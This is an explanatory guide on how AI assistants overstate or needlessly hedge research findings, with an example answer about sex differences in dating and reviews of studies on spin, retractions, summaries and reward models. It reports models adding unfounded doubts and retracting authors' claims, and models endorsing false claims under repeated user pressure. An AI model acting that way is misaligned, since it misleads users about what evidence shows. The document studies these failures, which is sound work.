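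Both explanations are causal, so both start at low. No large effect or dose-response pattern raises either of them, and they stay there. As in the night-shift dispute, both explanations can be partly right, and the wording should allow for that:

> Researchers disagree about why these differences exist. Evolved tastes and unequal social roles may both contribute, but comparisons between countries have not separated their effects. Studies that follow people's preferences as their own incomes change would help.

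### A complete answer

Suppose a user asks, "Are men and women really different when it comes to dating and sex, or is that a myth?" The assistant can state the survey findings without a qualifier, call the evidence for menstrual cycle effects very weak, and say "researchers disagree" only about the causes. The grades in brackets are for someone checking the answer, and the user would not see them. Sentences without a grade introduce a claim or report a dispute.

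> In surveys across dozens of countries, men on average say they care somewhat more than women do about a partner's looks, and women say they care somewhat more than men do about a partner's money (*high*). Men also report more interest in casual sex and a stronger sex drive (*high*). If you picked a man and a woman at random, the man would report the stronger drive about 69% of the time, though part of that gap may come from how people answer (*moderate*). What people say they want only weakly predicts how they feel about someone they have met (*moderate*). Once people have met, looks and earning prospects seem to matter about equally to men and women (*moderate*). The evidence that women prefer more masculine men on their fertile days is very weak, mainly because larger studies haven't found it (*very low*). Researchers disagree about why the differences exist, and comparing countries hasn't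 settled it. Evolved tastes may play a part (*low*), and so may unequal incomes and social roles (*low*). These are averages, and men and women overlap a lot, so you can't tell from them what any one person wants (*high*).

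## How models come to overstate findings

Language models often drop qualifiers from findings. In an answer about dating and sex, for example, "men on average say they care somewhat more about looks" might become "men care more about looks", which leaves out that the difference is an average, how large it is, and that the evidence is what people say. Some of the papers models learn from already contain overstated claims. Models then state findings more broadly when they summarise them and strengthen the wording when they rewrite it.

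### Abstracts and spin

A model may know a paper only from its abstract, because many full texts are behind paywalls. Thelwall tested whether abstracts claim more than the papers themselves, using about 14,000 articles from eight journals. He had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rate how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). In six journals, on subjects such as electronics and healthcare, the claims were weakest in the discussion. In the social science and humanities journals, they were about equally strong in all three sections.

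This study therefore gives little reason to think that social science abstracts usually overstate their papers. It relied on one model's ratings of one publisher's journals. The model had the whole article each time, so we don't know how it would have described the findings from the abstract alone. Individual abstracts can still mislead, as the one for the 45-country survey of mate preferences does about age.

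Models are also susceptible to *spin*, wording that makes a result look better than the data justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) reports that spin in the abstracts of cancer studies influenced models more than it influenced clinicians and medical researchers. The models could identify spin when asked, but they still repeated it in plain-language summaries.

### Retracted papers

A model may keep repeating a paper's findings after a journal has retracted it for errors, misconduct or ethical violations. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2024 test of gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 on 217 widely discussed papers. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected or seriously criticized. The model assessed the quality of each paper 30 times, and none of its 6,510 assessments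 mentioned a retraction.

The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It called the claim true or probably true in 44% of replies, consistent with research in 10%, partly true in 13%, and false in only 1%. A retraction doesn't prove a claim false, since other studies may support it. But one of the 61 claims, about the earliest known cheetah, rested entirely on a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the paper behind it in 2012.

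Later open models did little better. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three of them directly about 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%, and their explanations were often wrong. The models almost never called a sound paper retracted. They also couldn't have identified bad papers by reading them, because they reported "clear errors" in most of the ordinary articles they were given.

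All these models worked offline. An assistant with web search can look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, and it should do this for any paper its answer depends on. Such a check would show that the 86% replication rate discussed earlier comes from a retracted paper.

### Summaries that widen the claim

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It checked whether the models had turned a limited claim into a generic statement, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Another abstract said that its results had implications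 for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that communicators should consider more formal designs.

Of 100 medical journal abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad forms. The table shows how many of the summaries did, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
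| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Telling models to be accurate made most of them more likely to make broad claims, and nearly doubled the odds of such a claim across the whole study. The cause is unknown, but Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They didn't test this.

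They also recommend Claude models, because none of the three they tested produced summaries that differed significantly from the original abstracts. That is weak evidence that Claude models summarise faithfully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used broad forms in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate in the abstracts, and the difference was slightly short of statistical significance (p = 0.064).

People summarising the same research did better than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 full-length medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, while the odds of containing a broad claim were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7). Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate,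 might have done worse than the specialists.

These percentages measure departures from the source's wording, and some of the broader claims may be true. A summary could also count as broad even if it kept a word like "may". The models are now old, and most of the texts were medical. Still, someone who asks for a summary of a paper expects to learn what the paper claims, and the claims in these summaries were often broader than the paper's.

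Assistants that search for and combine many sources can also leave out one side of a dispute. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit in which such systems gave one-sided answers to debated questions and made many statements that their listed sources didn't support.

### How people and models read generic statements

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how different readers interpret generic statements such as "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks". They recruited 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, and ran ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 50 times each. The participants and models all rated 18 research conclusions on five-point scales. Each conclusion appeared as a generic statement, in the past tense, or with a hedge, depending on the version of the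 survey.

The table shows how far each group's average rating of the generic versions differed from that of laypeople.

| Group | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists may therefore intend a generic statement narrowly while the public reads it more broadly. A model that summarises the paper could widen this gap, since both models rated generic statements as broader and more credible than any human group did. The models' ratings of breadth were even further above laypeople's for past-tense claims, so the past tense evidently limits a claim less for these models than for people.

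Survey ratings don't show how a model will write, but the researchers also asked which sentence best reported a significant, medium-sized treatment effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its runs, compared with 6% of people. Its stated reason was that hedging could "dilute the message". Most people (64%) chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek (56%), so not all models favor generic statements.

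Writers can avoid generic statements without sounding less credible. Overall, participants rated past-tense claims very slightly more credible than generic ones, but hedged claims a little less credible.

### Rewriting that changes the certainty

A model can keep every fact in a sentence and still make it sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan. Qwen3 8B's rewrite presented the disease as the cause.

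To measure such changes, Belem and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5.4 mini, the original and rewritten texts, unlabelled. It picked the one that stated the main finding with more certainty, or reported no clear difference. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. They checked this method with 129 people, and the model's judgements matched the average human judgement better than a typical person's did. But people agreed with each other only weakly, so many readers probably wouldn't notice some of the changes the model detected.

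Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. When they paraphrased the scientific findings, the certainty changed in 38% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. When they rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times*, it changed in 44% to 75%. The same method detected a change in only 24% of human-written news reports on these findings, though the journalists weren't doing quite the same task. Rates for the radiology sentences were lower, at 13% to 38%.

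Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often, and on radiology reports Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. When rewriting news, larger models still changed certainty, but not always in the same direction.

| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|
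| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 understated findings about twice as often as it overstated them, so an editor can't correct every model by toning down its claims.

Repeated rewriting can make overstatement worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, nearly all of the change happened in the first round. Belem and colleagues also found no meaningful link between a model's own view of a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty.

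Instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the certainty of the original, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The models then raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so the average was roughly right. But about 40% of sentences were still wrong, and the balance does little to help a reader who sees only one of them.

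Making a model's output less random doesn't reliably prevent overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad claims at a *temperature* of 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased certainty distortion, mostly by making claims sound more certain. The two studies measured different things, so both results may be right.

### Training that penalises hedges

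Models may overstate findings partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model on differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with phrases such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and hedged answers scored −1.86. In the human preference data behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters disliked hedges but didn't favour emphatic wording. The difference in hedging is small, and raters may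 have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse in other ways.

Zhou and colleagues studied models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, which are now mainly of historical interest, but newer reward models have the same bias. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes a later study in which both a reward model and a language model trained on preferences favored very certain answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them much newer than the one in the 2024 study. They gave each model identical answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five preferred wrong answers without the hedge to the same answers with it. Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

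Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing the part of each reward model's internal representation that tracked hedging, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Developers who look for the bias could therefore correct it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that, in every language it tested, people rely too much on confidently worded answers, so ordinary users' ratings may not reveal the problem.

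It is less clear that this training makes models overstate research. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses doubt about one's memory, and a reward model might respond differently to "the evidence is weak". The tests also used questions with known answers, and the reward models behind companies' best assistants may differ from these open ones. Belem and colleagues point out that a model might instead have learned the conventions of science journalism, which favours bold claims, and followed them when asked to write news.

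### Checks for a draft

An editor can catch many of these errors by putting the draft beside its source. Suppose the source is a survey:

> Among 412 Dutch office workers surveyed in 2022, those who worked from home more often were slightly more satisfied with their jobs (r = 0.12). This may reflect greater autonomy.

And suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Working from home makes employees happier because it gives them more autonomy.

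| Check | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 412 Dutch office workers became "employees" | Say who took part |
| Tense | A result from 2022 became a standing truth | Use the past tense for a single study |
| Size | "Slightly" and r = 0.12 disappeared | Give the number or a fair word for it |
| Design | The reader can't tell that this was a survey | Name the kind of study |
| Hedge | "May reflect" became "because" | Restore the hedge to the claim it belongs to |
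| Causal verb | "Makes" and "gives" turn a correlation into a cause | Use "was associated with" or describe the pattern |

Verbs such as "boosts", "reduces" and "leads to" can imply causation just as "because" does, so causal wording deserves a separate search. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a careful answer based only on a correlation should acknowledge that the evidence can't establish a cause, identify a specific obstacle such as confounding, and propose a study that could help. "Correlation is not causation" does only the first, and it applies equally to any correlation.

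These checks make a draft as cautious as its source, which isn't enough if the source overstates its findings. Peters and Chin-Yee quote an abstract in which disinformation had "strong detrimental effects" on people's beliefs about climate change, with an effect of −0.16. If that is a standardised difference, as the symbol in the abstract suggests, it is smaller than the conventional threshold for a small effect. The editor should therefore check adjectives against numbers in the source as well as in the draft.

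The checks on tense and population apply mainly to single studies. When many good studies support a general claim, the present tense is appropriate, and an editor who put "men are taller than women on average" in the past tense would make it less accurate. For the survey of Dutch workers, the corrected summary would be:

> In a 2022 survey of 412 Dutch office workers, those who worked from home more often were slightly more satisfied with their jobs (r = 0.12). Greater autonomy may be the reason, but people in better jobs may also find it easier to work from home. A trial that randomly assigned home-working days could help separate these explanations.

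## How models come to hedge without reason

The corrected summary of the Dutch survey adds that people in better jobs may find it easier to work from home. This hedge shows readers where the conclusion stops holding. If a model also added, "Job satisfaction is complex, so readers should treat these findings with caution," that hedge would be unnecessary because it doesn't refer to any limitation in the survey.

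Other needless hedges look more specific. "The survey doesn't show that working from home suits everyone" sounds like a criticism of the evidence, but nobody had claimed that it does. The similar sentence "The survey doesn't show that working from home makes people happier" is useful because many readers will jump to that conclusion. An editor can't tell which hedge is needed from the wording alone, and has to know what the source claimed and what readers are likely to infer from it.

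### Defensive writing

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* provides the most detailed measurements of this habit. The researchers asked 12 models to revise each of 77 paragraphs so that it would hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed. The models saw only the paragraph and a note on where in the paper it came from.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared every sentence with the original paragraph and counted *ungrounded qualifications*. A sentence counted if it denied that the results showed something, raised a doubt that the original didn't contain, or limited a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. To check the counts, the researchers planted sentences of known types in the paragraphs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and genuine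 limitations.

The same model tracked what happened to the 482 claims in the original paragraphs. A claim was "softened" if the rewrite made it more tentative or narrower, and "retracted" if the rewrite denied that the original claim was true or that the authors had shown it. The table gives the results for some of the models.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
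|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The original authors wrote roughly one ungrounded qualification per 2,500 words, while GPT-6-astra wrote one per 106. Across GPT versions, the rate rose clearly from GPT-5.5 on. Retractions were rare before GPT-6-astra, which rejected 38 of the 482 claims. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed close to the original authors' rate, so a capable model doesn't have to hedge this often.

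How much the models hedged depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked only for polishing, all 12 models, including GPT-6-astra, hedged about as often as the authors had. Asking a model to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and led even GPT-4o to add qualifications. Asking it to maximise the paper's chances of acceptance had much less effect, although the stakes for the authors were the same. The models apparently react more to expected criticism than to the stakes.

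Requests that didn't mention reviewers also triggered the habit. This table gives ungrounded qualifications per 100 words for three requests.

| Request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6-astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it hold up under peer review | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

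The instruction to make claims as strong as the evidence warrants nearly describes what an assistant should do with any finding. It halved GPT-6-astra's rate and its retractions, which fell from 6.2% of claims to 3.1%, but the model still softened about as many claims as before (31% against 33%). The instruction didn't help GPT-5.5 at all. Developers therefore can't rely on it to stop needless hedging.

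Criticising its own draft can also make a model hedge more. In another experiment, each model wrote a critical review of a paragraph and then revised the paragraph to answer the review, without any new results. After one round, GPT-6-astra had retracted 25% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18%, GPT-5.5 11% and Claude Opus 5.5 1%. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. The models had invented doubts and then presented them as findings. An assistant that reviews its own answer before sending it could do the same, unless it checks each doubt against the source.

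### How much of the caution was justified

A model that sees only one paragraph can't check whether the rest of the paper supports it. So two PhD students read the full papers and judged the changes GPT-6-astra had made when told to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that 18 were retractions. Both considered 13 of these warranted and only one unnecessary, and none of the 18 removed a claim that both students found supported. Half or nearly half of the retracted claims were overstated or contradicted by the paper's own results, and as many were explanations that the results couldn't confirm. In one case, GPT-6-astra rightly retracted a claim that the length of the inputs explained a result, because the experiments never separated length from other differences between the datasets.

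GPT-6-astra was less successful with claims that needed no correction. One paper stated that the journal *eLife* simplifies its lay summaries more than another source does, and the paper's readability scores confirmed this. GPT-6-astra, which hadn't seen the scores, wrote that the summaries' authorship and length alone didn't establish the claim.

The students also judged 60 added qualifications, 36 of them from GPT-6-astra and the rest from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. The redundant ones were true but told a careful reader nothing new, often because the original sentence had already limited the claim. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatement, but most of the added qualifications only made the text longer.

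These judgements come from two people and a small number of rewrites. Lack of information doesn't fully explain why models hedge without reason. When the researchers gave models a sheet listing all of a paper's results, good and bad, and asked for a discussion paragraph, GPT-6-astra included at least one ungrounded qualification every time.

The papers were all in computer science, where a typical claim is that one method beats another on a test. Nobody has run the same experiment on answers about minimum wages or mate preferences. The most likely parallel is an assistant that has read only a paper's abstract. If a user asks it to be accurate, it may raise doubts about sampling or confounding that the full paper already answers.

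### Who rewards the extra hedges

AI reviewers gave these paragraphs higher scores for hedging, unlike the reward models in the previous section, which marked answers down for it. Two models scored GPT-6-astra's rewrites from 1 to 10, and those that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored 1.22 points higher on average than those that only polished the text. The researchers then had another model delete just the ungrounded qualifications from 144 rewrites by four models, and the average score fell by 0.82. Some of that drop may be due to lost content, since scores fell by only 0.41 where the deletions were shortest.

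Human readers reacted differently. Four PhD students read 20 of the paragraphs, each in one of the two versions. They found the defensive versions harder to read and rated the authors as less certain, at 3.4 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4 for the polished versions. They answered every comprehension question correctly with both versions.

The reviewers were asked whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, which partly explains the scores. A model that follows this instruction should reward correct narrowing, but the reviewers also rewarded narrowing that a careful reader didn't need. A company that trained an assistant on such scores could teach it to hedge. The researchers couldn't see how OpenAI trained its models, so they don't know whether this happened.

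### False balance

An assistant can also misstate the strength of evidence without hedging any single sentence. *False balance* means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported rejection of it as equally credible. The term comes from criticism of journalists, who sometimes gave climate scientists and their opponents equal space. An answer that sets out "two schools of thought" on whether vaccines cause autism has the same fault, even if it describes each school accurately.

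Hedging without reason is harder to avoid on social science questions, because an assistant may be right to present two sides on one part of a question but not on another. In the mating example, it should present two sides on what causes the differences in stated preferences, but not on whether those differences exist.

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested the common worry that models drift towards false balance when a user sounds sceptical. Cheon asked three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions asked about established facts, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon added remarks that made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 answers.

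None of the models shifted to false balance in these single exchanges. When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus. Qwen's use of such language increased less, and Mistral's barely changed. Another model compared pairs of Llama's answers and judged the one written for the sceptic more assertive 64% of the time.

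This is reassuring about false balance, but Llama's reaction isn't ideal either. The evidence for human-caused warming is equally strong whoever asks. A sceptical user may need to hear more of that evidence, but the assistant shouldn't sound surer merely because the user has doubts.

On vaccines, however, scepticism slightly weakened Llama's rebuttals of myths. In longer conversations, with five turns of increasing scepticism about climate change, Llama became less assertive about established facts and more assertive in correcting myths. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its average assertiveness hardly changed. Qwen became less assertive overall, and Mistral became more assertive. Cheon used few questions in this part of the study, so the directions of the changes are more informative than their exact sizes.

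Mistral's steadiness in single exchanges may not reflect a firm position. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user had sounded neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were always right for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, which suggests that the user's doubt barely showed in Mistral's internal activity.

These models are much weaker than current assistants, and the questions had well-established answers. It is easier for a model to hedge too much on a disputed finding, because some uncertainty is correct and a little more looks reasonable.

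### When a user keeps pressing

Users can also pressure a model by repeating a claim. In *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, Hedrih (2026) describes a study in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times in a single conversation. The statements ranged from "Cheese is green" to less obviously false ones such as "Coffee stunts your growth".

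ChatGPT 3.5, by far the oldest model in the study, accepted 3 of the statements on first presentation and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. In some conversations it switched back and forth between agreeing and disagreeing. It endorsed misinformation in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.08% (four replies) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These counts include replies that rejected the statement but added another significant falsehood. Less familiar statements also produced a disproportionate share of the errors, which matters for social science because most of its findings are less familiar than everyday facts.

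Chatbots can give in more often to subtler pressure when the facts are obscure. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit in which researchers asked five chatbots more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. Each chatbot produced true and false statements, checked them, and answered again after a nudge from the user. Claude resisted best, while Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time. The chatbots had probably learned less about the plots of novels than about everyday facts, which would make them easier to sway when a user disagreed.

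Both studies focused on whether a model accepted a falsehood, so they would miss a common way of giving in, where the model never agrees with the user but falls back on saying "there are different views on this". A study of contested findings would have to measure this response as well.

Repeating a claim, however often, adds no evidence for it if the user would be just as likely to repeat it were it false. But if the user points to a failed replication that the assistant had overlooked, the assistant ought to change its answer. The grading sheet helps to separate these cases. Before softening a finding, the assistant should be able to say which line of the sheet the user's message has changed. "You're wrong" doesn't change any line, but "those surveys only covered students" may lower the grade for risk of bias or indirectness.

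### What developers and governments ask for

Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on values, so it is reasonable to ask an assistant to present both sides. This duty conflicts with accuracy when a factual finding helps one political side, because the assistant can look neutral by making the finding sound more doubtful than it is. Developers and governments have both written rules that are relevant to this conflict.

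OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The first version, from 2024, told models not to give undue weight to less credible opinions. But in one of its examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the recommended reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, criticizes its two-sidedness and calls for models to separate facts from values.

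OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a summary of the 2025 version, describes the principle "Seek the truth together", under which models should default to objectivity and avoid steering users towards an agenda. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) adds that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction.

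OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company responds to the conflict by making truthfulness and objectivity defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for a one-sided essay against rent control and get one, but the model shouldn't change its account of the facts just because a user sounds hostile to a finding. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its system messages, the background instructions it gives ChatGPT.

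The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow it fully. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing, and that an August update to the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The defensive-writing experiments came after both changes but tested other models on a different task.

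The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Claude should hold back mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The constitution rejects false balance, and where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Claude's confidence should also follow the evidence when the evidence conflicts with an official body's position.

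A rule that models should state well-supported findings plainly and hedge on uncertain ones depends on judging correctly whether the evidence is clear or ambiguous. A model that treats every politically sensitive finding as ambiguous could hedge needlessly and still appear to follow the rule. It would do better to assess the strength of the evidence before considering whether the topic is sensitive.

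The US government has addressed the problem through its AI purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and required "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. Under the truth-seeking principle, models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts for language models and to give users a way to report answers that break them.

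The truth-seeking principle ties uncertainty to the state of the information, so hedging only because a topic is political would violate it. The neutrality principle is harder to apply. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, and an official might see a well-supported finding on hiring discrimination as such dogma. A company worried about losing a contract could then make its model hedge such findings, much as GPT-6-astra hedged when it expected a critical reviewer. A government with the opposite politics could create the same pressure to hedge other findings.

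### Three tests for a hedge

An assistant can check each hedge in a draft by asking three questions:

- Does the hedge name its reason?
- Would deleting it change what a reader should believe?
- Would the assistant use the same hedge on an equally supported finding of the opposite political colour?

Suppose a model has graded the evidence as moderate for two findings. One is that rent control reduces the supply of rental homes, which conservatives in the US tend to welcome. The other is that employers invite fewer applicants with Black-sounding names to interview, which progressives cite more often. The table applies the tests to hedges that might appear in the model's answers.

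| Hedge | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Housing policy is a complex and sensitive subject." | Names no reason | Delete it |
| "These findings may not apply outside the large cities studied", after a sentence that already limits the claim to large cities | Names a reason but changes nothing | Delete it |
| "Researchers sent fictional applications, so these studies don't show who would have got the job." | Names a reason and changes what a reader should believe | Keep it |
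| "Some studies suggest" for hiring, but "studies show" for rent control | Treats equal evidence unequally | Use the same wording for both |

Asking for a reason catches the vaguest hedges, but a model can easily give a reason that is true and useless, so it also has to imagine the sentence without the hedge. If a careful reader would believe the same thing either way, the hedge is redundant, like most of those the PhD students checked. A hedge can still be worth keeping if it only changes how far a reader should trust the size of an effect.

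High stakes may be a reason to check a finding more thoroughly, but they don't excuse a hedge that fails these tests.

The political comparison needs care because two findings with equal support can have different weaknesses. The hiring studies are limited by their use of fictional applications, a problem that research on rent control doesn't share. The assistant should therefore compare how readily it mentions each finding's main weakness, rather than expect identical wording. If it explains what the hiring studies leave out but not why cities with rent control may differ from other cities, it should keep the caveat about hiring and add the one about rent control.

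## Getting a model to weigh evidence and state its strength

The three tests for a hedge work only if the assistant has graded the evidence correctly. It can grade from memory or look up the studies and assess them. Researchers have tested parts of both approaches, though mostly in medicine and biology.

### Asking a model for a grade

A model might have learned from its training text which claims rest on strong evidence, even if its answers don't show it. In June 2026 Tayebi Arasteh looked for such knowledge in 22 open models, using medical claims whose evidence was graded high, moderate, low or very low. As a model processes a sentence, it produces lists of numbers called *activations*. Tayebi Arasteh trained a weighted sum of these numbers to predict each claim's grade, and also asked the models to state the grade themselves.

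The formula had a median AUROC of 71.8. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the percentage chance that a method scores a random item from one group higher than a random item from another. Random guessing gets 50 and a perfect ranking gets 100. Suppose a method scores three well-supported claims at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two poorly supported ones at 0.5 and 0.2. The well-supported claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it measures discrimination, not calibration. Because there were four grades, Tayebi Arasteh compared each one with the other three and averaged the results.

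The models stated the right grade only 22% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random. Giving them eight graded examples didn't help. Tayebi Arasteh's own checks count against the idea that the models represented the strength of the evidence internally but failed to state it. A program that only counted words and letter sequences reached an AUROC of 78.9, and adding the models' activations didn't improve it. The claims came from several databases with different styles and different mixes of grades, so a method could often predict the grade from the style.

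If the formula had captured strength of evidence, it should also work on unfamiliar material. It scored 52.0, barely better than a coin flip, when trained on two grading systems and tested on a third. It scored 58.0 on medical topics left out of its training, with results ranging from 38.7 for excessive drinking to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores came from topics whose claims all belonged to one database. The smallest model gave the best results, which would be odd if the formula were detecting real understanding.

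The stated grades are also weak evidence that models can't grade research. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, and their grades reflected how each trial's risk of bias compared with that of other trials in the database. The models saw only one sentence about the result and nothing about the trial's methods. Even the formula, which was trained on more than 14,000 graded claims, was right only 47% of the time, while always answering "low" would have been right 49% of the time. The study does give a good reason not to ask for a grade without supplying the studies.

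### Weighing results the model can see

In the biology experiment described in the opening section, Igoe and colleagues did supply the results. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, covers how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. The model reads a hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments, such as the same drug's effect on another type of cell, then gives the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis. Direct tests had supported exactly half of the hypotheses.

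GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well but gave them probabilities that were too low. Their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

Igoe and colleagues also revealed the results one at a time, measured how much each one changed the model's probability, and found that the models overreacted. Qwen3, a smaller open model, overreacted the most of all when it answered without reasoning first. When a result led it to raise the odds of a hypothesis tenfold, the outcomes justified raising them by only about a third. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 overreacted less. Random variation in the answers makes the overreaction look somewhat larger than it is.

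A model can be underconfident and still overreact if its confidence starts too low and then changes too much after each result. In social science, such a model might treat a finding as established until it reads about one failed replication, then call it debunked. One failed replication with low power should only modestly lower the probability that the finding is true, as an earlier calculation showed.

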